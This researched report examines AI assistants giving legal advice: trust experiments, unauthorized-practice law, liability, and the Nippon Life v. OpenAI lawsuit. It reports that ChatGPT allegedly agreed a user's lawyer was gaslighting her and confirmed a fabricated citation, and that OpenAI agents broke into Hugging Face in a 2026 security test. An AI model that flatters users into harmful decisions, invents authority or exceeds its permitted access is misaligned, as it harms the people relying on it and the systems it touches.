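Schneiders and colleagues ran three experiments with people living in the UK. In the first, 100 people each read 18 short problems about traffic, planning or property, with advice from either GPT-4o or a lawyer. They rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice. Half of them knew whether each piece of advice came from GPT-4o or a lawyer. The second experiment repeated the version in which people didn't know the source.

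| Condition | Advice from GPT-4o | Advice from lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Author hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Author hidden, second experiment (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| Author named (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |

When people didn't know the source of the advice, they preferred GPT-4o's to a lawyer's by half a point or less. When they knew, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Knowing that GPT-4o wrote the advice didn't put them off, and they were about as willing to act on it as on a lawyer's.

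In the third experiment, 110 people tried to tell whether advice came from a lawyer or GPT-4o. They did only a little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. GPT-4o's advice was shorter than the lawyers' but harder to read, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality. The researchers didn't check whether any of the advice was correct, and none of the participants in the experiments had a real dispute at stake.

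*Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examined 153 Reddit posts by people who described using AI legal advice in real disputes. A minority reported checking the advice, for example by asking other models or posting it for other Reddit users to assess, though others may have checked without saying so. People who post on Reddit also aren't typical of everyone with a legal problem. Asking another model is a weak check if both models default to American law, as those in Wang and Suresh's study tended to do in English.

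*The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on general information searches, found that trusting the chatbot helped people when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Making people more suspicious of every answer would therefore lead them to reject some correct answers, so they need a way to tell which ones to doubt.

### Whether warnings and links help

In August 2024, ChatGPT's standard warning read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that people who see such a notice repeatedly may stop noticing it, or take it as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. If so, a stronger disclaimer like the one New York City added to its chatbot could backfire.

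Links to sources can do more to help people spot wrong answers, depending on what they show. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested chatbots that answer questions about data. On average, people rated the accuracy of incorrect statements at 1.63 with no explanation, 0.03 with the underlying code, and −2.17 with citations. Citations also raised the ratings of correct statements, so they didn't just make people more sceptical.

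Those citations highlighted inconsistencies. The legal equivalent would be to show the 30 days in the Texas statute beside the assistant's answer of 21 days, whereas an ordinary link leaves the tenant to make that comparison.

Schneiders and colleagues didn't vary warnings, links or stated uncertainty, so their experiments can't show whether any of these would change what people do with legal advice. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes an apparent lack of research on whether self-represented litigants can judge the quality of AI-generated legal writing. Liu and colleagues point out that these litigants lack the commercial databases lawyers can use to check it, and that many don't know AI can invent cases.

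### The access-to-justice argument

Supporters often argue that these tools improve access to justice because many people have no lawyer, the tools are cheap, and an imperfect answer may be better than none.

The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported in 2022 that low-income Americans get no help or not enough with 92 percent of their civil legal problems. But AI assistants may not reach the people who need them most. In the British survey, chatbot users were younger than other people with disputes and more likely to be male and employed.

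After ChatGPT's release, the share of self-represented plaintiffs in American federal courts with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford the filing fee, fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent. But total self-represented filings grew by more than half, so the number of people suing with a waiver probably rose by about 30 percent.

Whether an imperfect answer is better than none depends on what the person would otherwise have done. Zhang and colleagues model the choice for someone with a claim worth *v*. A lawyer charges *p* and wins with probability *L*. A person acting alone wins with a lower probability, *S*, and puts in drafting effort worth *d*, which AI reduces by a share *a*. The expected values are:

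- hiring a lawyer: *Lv* − *p*
- suing alone: *Sv* − (1 − *a*)*d*
- doing nothing: 0

Suppose a tenant is owed a $2,000 deposit. A lawyer would charge $1,800 and win 80 percent of the time, while the tenant alone would put in $900 worth of effort and win 40 percent of the time. On average, the tenant would lose $200 by hiring the lawyer and $100 by suing alone, so the tenant gives up. If an assistant halves the effort, the tenant would gain $350 on average by suing alone, and so gains access to the court.

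This calculation assumes that the assistant doesn't change the tenant's chance of winning. If the assistant gives the wrong state's rule and that chance falls to 20 percent, suing alone is worth −$50, so the tenant would have done better to give up. The break-even chance is 22.5 percent. The loss is greater for someone who would otherwise have had a lawyer. In the lawsuit Kalish describes, an insurer alleges that a woman fired her lawyers after ChatGPT agreed that they had "gaslit" her.

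Doing nothing can seriously hurt a person who is being sued. A tenant who ignores an eviction case will usually lose by default, so even a clumsy response can help if it arrives on time. But court papers usually state the deadline for responding, and a tenant who instead trusts a later date from an assistant could lose their home because of that answer.

Some mistakes are harder to reverse than others. A tenant can correct a poorly worded letter to a landlord, but may not be able to undo a signed agreement that gives up the right to sue. The argument that an imperfect answer is better than none is therefore stronger for explaining or drafting a letter than for deadlines and settlements, where a wrong answer can leave someone worse off.

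AI assistants cost users little until something goes wrong. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* describes a case in which a court ordered a plaintiff who had filed fake citations to pay more than $66,000 of the other side's legal fees. That case was extreme, and the judge also found that the plaintiff had acted in bad faith.

Some of the burden falls on other people too. Shah and Levy found that the average self-represented case now has 23.3 docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded events) in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before ChatGPT. The number has also risen in cases with lawyers on both sides, so self-represented litigants aren't the only cause. *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (2026), written from the defence side, describes plaintiffs copying AI-generated arguments into complaints without regard to the jurisdiction,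 and opposing lawyers having to spend time answering them.

### Evidence of benefit

The clearest sign of a benefit in the court data is the rise in settlements. Shah and Levy found that, among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter before ChatGPT to more than 900 by mid-2025. The share of cases that settled rose from 20 to 23 percent, and the share that self-represented people clearly lost fell from 19 to 13 percent. Dismissals rose from 60 to 63 percent, and outright wins stayed below 1 percent. Shah and Levy consider these outcomes little changed, while Georgetown Law thinks the improvements deserve more attention. The data don't show how much money anyone received or whether AI helped them get it.

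Cohen-Sasson compared complaints flagged for signs of AI use with other complaints. The flagged complaints cited more law, but courts dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the others. Among cases that reached a clear judgment, plaintiffs won 6.4 percent of the flagged ones and 8.4 percent of the others. That difference could be due to chance, because only 47 flagged cases got that far. AI may have added citations without strengthening the cases, or it may have led people to file weaker ones. The figures could also change, because many recent cases are still open.

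The two studies are compatible because flagged complaints were about 18 percent of Cohen-Sasson's closed free-form cases, so their extra dismissals would raise the overall dismissal rate by only about one point. Cohen-Sasson also found that 79 percent of the flagged complaints came from people who hadn't appeared in the sample before, compared with 70 percent of the rest. Some of these people may have been unable to bring a case without AI, and if win rates hold steady, more people will win as filings increase. Cohen-Sasson adds that being heard by a court has value even for those who lose.

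Court records miss disputes that never reach a judge, including many of those in the British survey. A successful refund letter leaves no court record, and neither does a claim someone drops because an assistant wrongly said it was too late. JUSTICE plans follow-up interviews to begin finding out whether people acted on what the chatbots told them and how their disputes ended.

Interviews and court records can't show what the same people would have done without an assistant, and Shah and Levy note that everyone online gained access to each new model at the same time. A randomized trial could still compare two kinds of help. For example, a tenants' helpline that can't serve every caller could randomly split those it turns away into two equal groups, offering one group an assistant that lawyers have tested on local law and the other the court's self-help pages. Researchers would then compare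 how many people in each group missed a deadline, kept their home or recovered money.

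## Legal information, legal advice and the practice of law

In such a trial, the assistant and the court's self-help pages would differ in their legal position as well as in how much they helped. The pages give every reader the same text, while the assistant would discuss a tenant's own deposit with them. In most American states, only a licensed lawyer may give someone else that kind of individual guidance.

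Legal information explains the law or a legal procedure without applying it to a particular person's case. An example is "A Texas landlord has 30 days to return a deposit." Legal advice applies the law to a particular person's facts and tells them what they can or should do. An example is "Your landlord is five days late, so send a demand letter." The practice of law is the work that a state reserves for lawyers, which usually includes giving legal advice, drafting legal documents for other people and appearing for them in court. Doing this work without a licence is the unauthorized practice of law.

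### How states draw the line

Courts and legislatures use some or all of these tests to decide whether someone is practising law:

- whether the person applies the law to someone else's facts
- whether they recommend a course of action
- whether the other person trusts and relies on them as a client relies on a lawyer
- whether they claim to be a lawyer
- whether they draft legal papers for someone or appear in court for them

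Legal advice is usually defined as applying the law to specific facts and recommending what to do, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* (2025). But states weigh the tests very differently. Suppose a neighbour who isn't a lawyer, and never claims to be one, charges a tenant $50 for advice on whether to sue over a deposit. The table shows how three states' rules seem to apply. The Texas wording comes from the Texas Government Code's *Texas Statutes § 81.101*, and the other two states' wording comes from the National Center's paper.

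| State | What a person without a licence may not do | Does the neighbour break the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Claim to be an attorney and then represent someone in court, or give advice or prepare legal documents for pay | No |
| Georgia | Provide legal services or advice | Yes |
| Texas | Prepare court papers, manage a case for someone, or give advice or other services that require legal skill or knowledge | Probably |

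Other states offer less guidance. California's statute doesn't define the practice of law, and a court there described it as whatever attorneys do "in a representative capacity", which is nearly circular. *Two Ironies of UPL Laws* (McGowan, 2017) quotes a Maine court that admitted it had never defined the term. Spahn reports in a law journal that in 1994 the Virginia Bar decided a non-lawyer could give a company legal advice and even call herself its "general counsel".

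Unauthorized practice of law is punishable by up to a year in jail in California and two to ten years in prison in Texas, although prosecutions are rare.

### History and purpose

For decades after the American Revolution, many states let almost anyone practise law. Kalish cites New Hampshire, where an 1842 law gave this right to every citizen over 21, and Indiana, whose 1851 constitution gave it to every voter. Other states restricted who could represent people in court. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a brief because the agent who signed it for the litigant had no licence. The court described the licensing law as protection against the "ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders".

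Until the early twentieth century, people with no legal training could still draft documents and give guidance outside the courtroom. Bar associations, which represent lawyers, then campaigned for broader bans. They argued that the public needed protection, but lawyers also faced growing competition from corporations that did legal work without them. Illinois banned corporations from practising law in 1917. Two years later, New York's highest court said the restrictions were meant to protect the public from "ignorance, inexperience and unscrupulousness".

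Critics think the restrictions mainly protect lawyers' business. Moxley argues in *Zooming Past the Monopoly* (2015) that the profession often puts guarding clients against perceived risks ahead of competition and innovation, and that this harms consumers. Research cited in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* found that complaints about unauthorized practice come more often from lawyers than from consumers, and that most enforcement officials report few serious injuries in a given year. Schindler notes in a law review comment that private attorneys started the class actions accusing LegalZoom, a website that sells legal documents, of unauthorized practice.

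The lack of consumer complaints is weak evidence that bad advice is harmless, because people may not recognize bad advice when they get it. The harm is easier to see in immigration cases, where people who relied on non-lawyers have missed deadlines for legal residency and some have been deported.

### Five requests about one deposit

Suppose a tenant moved out of a home in Houston 35 days ago and gave the landlord a forwarding address in writing. The landlord has kept the $2,000 deposit without itemizing any deductions and now offers $400 to settle. The tenant asks an assistant for more and more help.

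| Request | Applies the law to the tenant's facts | Recommends a course of action | Drafts or appears for the tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What does the Texas statute say about deposits?" | No | No | No |
| "What can tenants do if a landlord misses the deadline?" | No | No | No |
| "Is my landlord late?" | Yes | No | No |
| "Should I take the $400 or sue?" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Write my claim and file it." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

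An AI assistant can answer a question about a statute by quoting it. It can also list a tenant's options, such as writing a demand letter or going to small claims court, without giving legal advice, as long as it doesn't recommend one.

The assistant can tell whether the landlord is late by subtracting 30 from 35 and checking that the tenant supplied a forwarding address. This is simple, but it applies the law to the tenant's facts. It wouldn't meet the National Center's full definition of legal advice, which also requires a recommendation, so states could disagree about whether it counts as advice.

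Answering the question about the $400 takes much more judgment. If a court found that the landlord had kept the whole deposit in bad faith, the landlord would owe $6,100 plus the tenant's legal fees. The assistant would have to estimate how likely that finding is and weigh it against a quick payment.

An assistant that writes the tenant's claim chooses what to ask for and which facts to include, and Texas's definition of the practice of law explicitly covers preparing court papers. If the tenant had already chosen a form and dictated every word, the assistant would do little more than type. An assistant that can operate a web browser might also submit the claim, which is closer to managing the case.

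Judging whether the assistant claims to be a lawyer, or whether the tenant trusts it like one, requires looking at the whole conversation rather than a single request. Most assistants say they aren't lawyers, so they don't meet the first test. A tenant who consults one before every decision may still rely on it as a client relies on a lawyer, although the assistant has no lawyer's duty of confidentiality. Under Alaska's rule, an assistant that never claimed to be a lawyer could apparently answer all five requests.

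Court clerks get requests like these every day. *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024) reports that guidance for Texas court staff lets them explain how to file a small claims action, but not whether that would be better than an ordinary civil action. Staff can tell someone who can't afford the filing fee what the options are, but not tell a divorced woman whether she is responsible for debts her ex-husband agreed to pay. A clerk following this guidance could show the Houston tenant the statute but could not count the days for the tenant.

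### The argument that assistants practise law

The case against assistants has four premises:

1. In most states, applying the law to someone else's facts or drafting their court papers is practising law.
2. Assistants do these things when users ask.
3. What matters is the work, not whether a person or a machine does it.
4. Neither the assistant nor the company that runs it has a licence.

If all four are true, then assistants, or the companies behind them, are practising law without authorization.

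The best evidence that AI assistants do work reserved for lawyers comes from *Auditing Chatbots*, which built a test from 65 court decisions about unauthorized practice. In one of them, a company in Ohio had drafted a court paper for a couple facing foreclosure. The researchers turned each decision into a conversation with three requests for the kind of help the court had reserved for lawyers. They ran every conversation on 23 models, three times with the user's state mentioned and three times without. Of the 26,910 replies, 58.4 percent contained work that counted as practising law. The rate ranged from 20.3 percent for Llama 3.3 70B to 88.5 percent for DeepSeek R1, and newer models generally had higher rates.

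The researchers wrote the requests to elicit prohibited work, so that figure doesn't show how often assistants cross the line in ordinary legal conversations. Their scoring rules were also strict. In the Ohio case, an answer crossed the line if it provided a template or cited a specific authority to support the couple's claims. A language model did the scoring, and its agreement with two human annotators was only moderate, at about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two annotators had worked on the scoring rules together but still disagreed about some answers, with agreement of 0.78. The court decisions were about help from non-lawyers, and a court might judge a chatbot differently.

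### A book for the public

One objection is that people have long been free to publish legal guidance for readers to apply to their own affairs. The leading example is Norman Dacey's 1965 book *How to Avoid Probate!*, a guide to keeping an estate out of the court process that follows a death. It had about 55 pages of text and 310 pages of forms for wills and trusts, and sold some 600,000 copies.

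The New York County Lawyers' Association took Dacey to court for practising law without a licence. A judge found him guilty of criminal contempt and fined him $250. An appeals court upheld the finding and barred the publisher and booksellers from selling his book in New York. One judge, Stevens, dissented in *New York County Lawyers' Ass'n v. Dacey*, writing that the essence of legal practice is "the representation and the advising of a particular person in a particular situation". Dacey's book went to the general public, and he had no relationship of trust with its readers. According to a later summary, *New York Lawyers' Assn. v. Dacey* (1967), the state's highest court reversed the ruling and adopted Stevens's dissent.

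Dacey had already lost a similar case in Connecticut, which involved a 30-page booklet about trusts. Cheong and colleagues cite that case as an example of a booklet that amounted to legal opinion. But according to Stevens, Dacey had also met customers, supervised them as they filled in the forms, and prepared wills and trusts to suit them. He earned a 6 percent commission on investments sold to them.

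When an assistant lists the Texas rules on deposits, it gives the tenant information that anyone could read, as the book did. If it also asks for the move-out date and writes the claim, it is helping a particular person in a particular situation, as Dacey did in Connecticut.

### A tool without a licence

Another objection is that an assistant is a tool, and a tool can't practise law. OpenAI has made this argument in a lawsuit brought by the insurer Nippon Life. *How AI-powered access to justice is impacting unauthorized practice of law regulations* (Butler, 2026) reports a discussion in which Cathy Cunningham, a legal editor, made the same point. Nathanael Player, who directs the Utah courts' self-help center, replied that the company behind the AI is a legal person even if the AI is not. On that view, a state could hold the company responsible, but a court would still have to decide whether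 a company gives advice when its software writes a reply that no employee has read.

The Minnesota State Bar Association's *A profession at the crossroads* (2024) observes that before language models, only humans could apply the law to specific facts. The question of whether software could do this had come up in Texas 25 years earlier, when the state's Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee sued to stop Parsons Technology from selling *Quicken Family Lawyer*. That program, which was simpler than a language model, helped users select a legal form and produced a document tailored to them.

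As PastPaperHero's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Comm. v. Parsons Tech., Inc* recounts, Parsons argued that practising law required contact between humans and that a ban would violate its freedom of speech. A federal court in Dallas rejected both arguments in January 1999. It reasoned that even advising someone whether to file a form requires legal skill and knowledge, according to a summary by Casebriefs.

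By April the legislature was considering a change to the statute, and the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (1999) mentions the Dallas ruling as background. The change excluded books, forms, software and similar products from the practice of law if they "clearly and conspicuously" state that they aren't a substitute for an attorney's advice. An appeals court then lifted the order against Parsons.

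The exemption isn't limited to programs that fill in forms, so it might cover an assistant that displays the required notice. But it refers to designing, publishing and selling products, and a court could decide that a long conversation about one tenant's dispute is a service instead. Another part of the statute, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 81.101. Definition*, lets judges decide that services it doesn't list also count as practising law.

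If the exemption applies, whether an assistant is practising law in Texas could depend on a disclaimer that is worded the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

### Legal advice as protected speech

A third objection is that, even if giving advice is practising law, the First Amendment's protection of free speech prevents a state from banning it. The nonprofit Upsolve has tested this argument in New York, where it wanted to train non-lawyer volunteers to give free advice to people facing debt-collection lawsuits. Upsolve said in its complaint that debt collectors win roughly 70 to 90 percent of such cases in the state by default, because the person being sued doesn't respond.

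New York has a one-page form for responding to debt lawsuits, with boxes for defences such as "It is not my debt". Upsolve's volunteers would follow a 12-page guide that explained which boxes to tick, depending on the client's answers to set questions. The volunteers would tell clients that they weren't lawyers.

In 2022 a federal judge temporarily barred the state from enforcing its rules against the programme. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, lifted that order in September 2025. It agreed that the rules restrict speech but held that they don't target any particular message. The state therefore had to meet only a moderately demanding test, which requires the rules to advance an important public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

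In March 2026 a different trial judge dismissed the case. Kaplan (2026), in *Memorandum Opinion Granting Motion to Dismiss and Order*, found that the state has an important interest in protecting people from incompetent or dishonest advisers, and that the rules still allow plenty of other speech. Upsolve could post its guide online with "all the same advice", but its volunteers couldn't use it to advise specific people about their cases, even if the volunteers told them that they weren't lawyers.

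On March 30 the Supreme Court declined to review the 2025 decision (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit*, 2026). Upsolve has appealed the dismissal to the Second Circuit. In *Upsolve v. James* (2026), a brief supporting Upsolve, Berry and Greenberg argue that New York turns a conversation into a crime solely because of its content. The Institute for Justice (2026), which represents Upsolve, objects that under the ruling no evidence could show that the law restricts too much speech. This second criticism seems stronger at this stage, because the Second Circuit has already rejected the argument about content, while Kaplan dismissed the case before Upsolve could present evidence about whether its volunteers helped or harmed anyone.

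None of these rulings decides whether an assistant's answers are protected speech, because Upsolve's case is about human volunteers. But Kaplan's distinction would be hard to apply to an assistant. Upsolve could lawfully publish its guide on a website, and a reader could paste it into an assistant and ask which boxes to tick. The reply might contain the same advice as the guide, but it would answer one person about their own case.

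### What legal experts would allow

Cheong and colleagues asked 20 people with legal backgrounds (12 attorneys, four law teachers, three law students and one researcher) how an AI assistant should respond to the public's legal questions. In August 2023 the participants discussed realistic questions, some taken from a Reddit forum for legal advice, and chose among seven kinds of response, which ranged from a content warning or a refusal to a recommended action.

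Most participants preferred responses in the middle of that range, such as providing relevant law or helping the user work through the question. Nobody chose a content warning, and few chose to recommend an action. Participants generally wanted assistants to avoid judging how the law applied to a specific case, predicting who would win, and weighing the costs and benefits of a decision. For example, an assistant could explain that driving under the influence is illegal in Washington State, but should not say whether a person who fell asleep in a parked car after drinking had broken that law. By this standard, an assistant could answer the Houston tenant's first two requests and should decline the other three.

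Participants also wanted assistants to ask follow-up questions, which could supply missing facts such as the user's location. This is hard to reconcile with their preference for general information, because the more facts an assistant gathers, the closer it gets to advising on a particular case. One attorney warned that narrowing down the facts and applying rules to them would "make the AI become your lawyer".

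The group was small, mostly American and recruited partly through personal contacts. OpenAI funded the project. Participants who used AI more often were more open to detailed, personalized answers, so lawyers might respond differently now that more of them use AI. The researchers didn't ask members of the public what they wanted.

AI companies have moved away from the experts' position. In its 2023 written principles, Anthropic told its models to choose the response that least gave the impression of specific legal advice. In the 2026 version, it compares its assistant to "a brilliant friend" with a lawyer's knowledge. In the *Auditing Chatbots* test, Claude Fable 5, released after that change, did work reserved for lawyers 35.6 percentage points more often than the older Claude Haiku 4.5. The change in principles may partly explain the difference, but the test also compared Anthropic's top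 paid model, Fable 5, with its free one, Haiku 4.5.

### Accurate but unlawful, wrong but lawful

Legal advice can be unlawful even when it is accurate. If one of Upsolve's volunteers correctly told a New Yorker that the time limit for suing over a debt had passed and which box to tick, the volunteer would still be practising law without a licence. Kaplan called Upsolve's promise of reliable advice "beside the point" because the question was whether the rules served their purpose in general, not in each case.

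A wrong answer can also be lawful under the rules on unauthorized practice. GetDepositBack's page overstates the deposit deadline in upstate New York by 16 days, but publishing it isn't practising law there because the page addresses readers in general. Other laws might still apply to the error.

There is a reasonable case for licensing advisers without judging each answer. A state can check an adviser's training and character in advance, but it can't check every piece of advice before someone acts on it. People may also rely more on advice about their own case than on a general guide.

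That reasoning is less convincing for assistants, because they often answer personal questions with general statements. If the Houston tenant asks whether the landlord is late and the assistant replies, "Texas landlords have 21 days," the reply is incorrect legal information. The tenant will apply it to the dispute, so it can do as much damage as wrong advice.

Avoiding advice can also make an answer less accurate. An assistant that refused to consider personal facts might give a tenant in a rent-stabilized New York home only the current 14-day rule, which would be wrong if the lease predates the 2025 change. It could avoid giving advice by stating both versions of the rule and which leases each covers, but the tenant would then have to work out which applied, as people do when they get information from a court clerk.

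Asking which state a tenant lives in is less of a problem, because the assistant can use the answer just to choose which rule to give. But in the *Auditing Chatbots* test, 21 of 23 models did work reserved for lawyers more often when the user named a state, with a median increase of 4.4 percentage points across all the models. Knowing the state may therefore make an assistant more likely to break the rules on practising law, even though it helps the assistant find the right law.

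Some states' rules come closer to addressing accuracy. North Carolina exempts websites that use people's answers to generate legal documents, but only if a lawyer licensed in the state has reviewed every template. This review could catch a wrong deadline in a form, though nobody can review every reply a model might write. In 2020, Utah's supreme court launched a programme that lets approved companies offer services that would otherwise be unauthorized practice. The companies must report data on their services, and the court can suspend them if they harm consumers. Under that approach, a regulator could act because an assistant gave Houston tenants the wrong deadline, whether or not the tenants had mentioned when they moved out.

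## Who is responsible when the answer is wrong

Utah's supreme court could suspend a company for giving a wrong deadline, but only if the company had joined its programme. Suppose an assistant tells a tenant in Albany that landlords have 21 days to itemize deductions from a deposit, when the limit is 14. The landlord's list arrives on day 18, too late to deduct anything, but the tenant relies on the assistant's answer and signs an agreement accepting $600 in charges. That agreement may prevent the tenant from recovering the money from the landlord, leaving only the company behind the assistant to pursue. There are four main grounds for holding such a company responsible.

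| Ground | Who can bring a case | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized practice of law | State authorities and, in some states, private parties | The company did work reserved for lawyers without a licence |
| False advertising | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and often consumers | The company made misleading claims about its product |
| Negligent misstatement | The person who relied on the answer | The company owed that person a duty of care and carelessly gave a wrong or misleading answer, and the person reasonably relied on it and lost money |
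| Product liability | A person the product harmed | The product had a defect that caused the harm, such as a risky design when a reasonable safer one existed |

Negligent misstatement is the legal claim that best fits the Albany tenant's case. "Landlords have 21 days" is a general statement, so giving it may not count as practising law. A false advertising claim requires an advertisement. Many states don't compensate purely financial losses in product liability cases, and the tenant has lost only money.

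The tenant may also have to work out which company to pursue, because the deployer, the organization that offers an assistant to the public, may not have built the model. For example, New York City deployed its business chatbot, but Microsoft supplied the technology.

### False advertising and the "robot lawyer"

The American company DoNotPay sold subscriptions to an online legal service that it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay settled, and the FTC's final order in early 2025 required it to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop claiming that its service performed like a real lawyer unless it had evidence.

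The order gives companies a reason to test a legal product before they make claims about it. But it sets no standard for the product's answers, and a company can comply by promising less. If the company behind the Albany tenant's assistant never advertised legal help, a case like this one would be hard to bring.

State attorneys general can use similar laws. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had violated their consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. That lawsuit isn't about legal guidance, but states could bring a similar one over wrong legal answers.

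### Negligent misstatement and Air Canada

Air Canada's chatbot, which New York's business commissioner cited as a warning, led to a ruling on negligent misstatement. Jake Moffatt had to fly to Toronto after a grandmother died in 2022, and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The reply linked to a page on the airline's site with the correct rule, which didn't allow claims after travel.

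In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal also saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the airline's website was right and another wrong, so the chatbot's link to the correct page did not excuse the airline.

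This ground of liability gives companies a direct reason to be accurate, because a correct answer is not a misstatement. It also gives them a reason to name the jurisdiction. If the assistant had written "In California, 21 days", the statement would have been true, and the Albany tenant could hardly argue that relying on it was reasonable.

But it is unclear how much the ruling would help that tenant. Other courts don't have to follow a Canadian small claims tribunal, and Air Canada was describing its own policy to its own customer. A general assistant answers questions about thousands of laws that the company running it didn't write, and a court would have to decide whether that company owes every user a duty of care. The company would probably also argue that its terms tell users not to rely on the answers, and if a court agreed, a standard warning could protect the company as well as an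 accurate answer would.

### The settled claim in Nippon Life v. OpenAI

The leading case on unauthorized practice of law by an AI company is Nippon Life Insurance Company of America's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in federal court in Chicago on March 4, 2026. The complaint (Nippon Life, 2026) quotes court records, but the rest of it consists of allegations that no court has tested.

Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance through an employer's group policy with Nippon. Nippon approved a claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow in August 2019 and stopped paying in November 2021. Dela Torre sued a year later, and they settled on January 2, 2024. Nippon paid an agreed sum, Dela Torre gave up all claims connected with the policy, and the court dismissed the case "with prejudice", meaning she could not sue over the same claim again.

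A year later, Dela Torre wrote to her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement. The lawyer replied that she had signed a release and could not reopen the case. Nippon alleges that she uploaded this reply to ChatGPT and asked whether the lawyer was gaslighting her, and that ChatGPT concluded he was. She then fired her lawyers and asked ChatGPT how to undo the settlement.

According to Nippon, ChatGPT drafted a motion under Rule 60(b), which lets federal courts reopen a final judgment for certain reasons. It included the argument that Dela Torre's own lawyer had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. The motion relied on Rule 60(b)(3) for this, but that provision concerns misconduct by the opposing party.

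The court denied the motion in February 2025, writing that Dela Torre's "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". By then she had sued two other companies, and she added Nippon to that case in March. Nippon counts 30 more filings in the first case after the motion to reopen, and 44 motions and similar requests in the second. It alleges that ChatGPT wrote or helped to write all of them. Its evidence includes the filings' phrasing and icons, such as a scales-of-justice symbol that also appears in ChatGPT's replies. Dela Torre has described ChatGPT in court papers as a tool for people without lawyers.

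One filing cited *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.*, 944 F. Supp. 2d 602, as a 2013 decision by a federal court in South Carolina about an arbitration clause. No case has that name and number. Nippon's complaint includes a screenshot in which ChatGPT confirms the citation and summarizes the case. In 2011, the Illinois Supreme Court did decide a *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.* that concerned an arbitration clause, so the citation seems to combine a real name with the wrong court, year and number. Nippon therefore goes a little too far in concluding that the case exists only in Dela Torre's papers and the "mind" of ChatGPT.

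### Three claims by the user's opponent

Nippon makes three claims against OpenAI:

- **Interference with a contract.** Nippon must show that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally, without justification, induced Dela Torre to break it, causing Nippon a loss.
- **Abuse of process.** Nippon must show that Dela Torre misused court procedures for an improper purpose. It alleges that she wanted revenge and that OpenAI aided her.
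- **Unlicensed practice of law.** Nippon argues that OpenAI, through ChatGPT, gave legal advice and drafted court papers in Illinois without a licence.

It wants $300,000 for its legal costs and $10 million in punitive damages. It also wants the court to bar OpenAI from giving Dela Torre any more legal help and from practising law in Illinois.

None of these claims requires Nippon to prove that ChatGPT gave a wrong answer. Better motions from ChatGPT might have increased Nippon's legal bills, since the court might have taken longer to reject them. The fabricated citation makes ChatGPT look unreliable, but Nippon could win the case without relying on it.

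Nippon is the opponent of Dela Torre, the user who followed the advice. If Nippon's allegations are true, she gave up her lawyers and spent more than a year on hopeless filings because of ChatGPT's replies. If Nippon won, she would get nothing and would also lose the assistant.

### OpenAI's defence

On May 15, 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports that the company argued ChatGPT is not a person and has no "degree of legal knowledge or skill". OpenAI described ChatGPT as a research aid that improves access to justice, and pointed out that users agree not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice. The company also argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use a tool to do it, and that it was up to the judge in her cases to decide whether her arguments were appropriate.

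OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT can't have the knowledge or intent that the other two claims require, because it generates text by predicting words. Kalish accuses the company of contradicting itself by praising ChatGPT's help with legal work and then describing it as a word predictor. But the two positions are compatible, because a tool can help with legal work without knowing any law, just as a calculator can help with a tax return.

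It is harder to determine what OpenAI itself knew and intended. In its reply, Nippon argued that OpenAI is responsible for its tool and that the way it trained the model showed an intent to interfere. Nippon also alleged that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's conversations because it monitors chats. This seems a weak basis for the contract claim, because scanning millions of conversations for prohibited content doesn't make the company aware of one woman's settlement, let alone show that the company wanted her to break it.

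Nippon has also cited OpenAI's account of how its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal and referred to what they knew, which Nippon considers inconsistent with the claim that ChatGPT merely predicts words. The wording may embarrass OpenAI, but agents in a 2026 security test are poor evidence of what the company intended when a user asked ChatGPT about a settlement in January 2025.

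The licensing claim doesn't depend on intent in the same way. OpenAI's best argument is that Dela Torre did the legal work herself, using a tool. Nippon's best answer is that she apparently didn't choose the rule, the arguments or the wording of her motion herself.

### One Illinois statute instead of another

Nippon used Illinois's nineteenth-century Attorney Act, under which "no person" may practise law without a licence. It could also have used the state's 1917 ban on corporations practising law, which Kalish considers the obvious fit for a company that allegedly gives legal advice.

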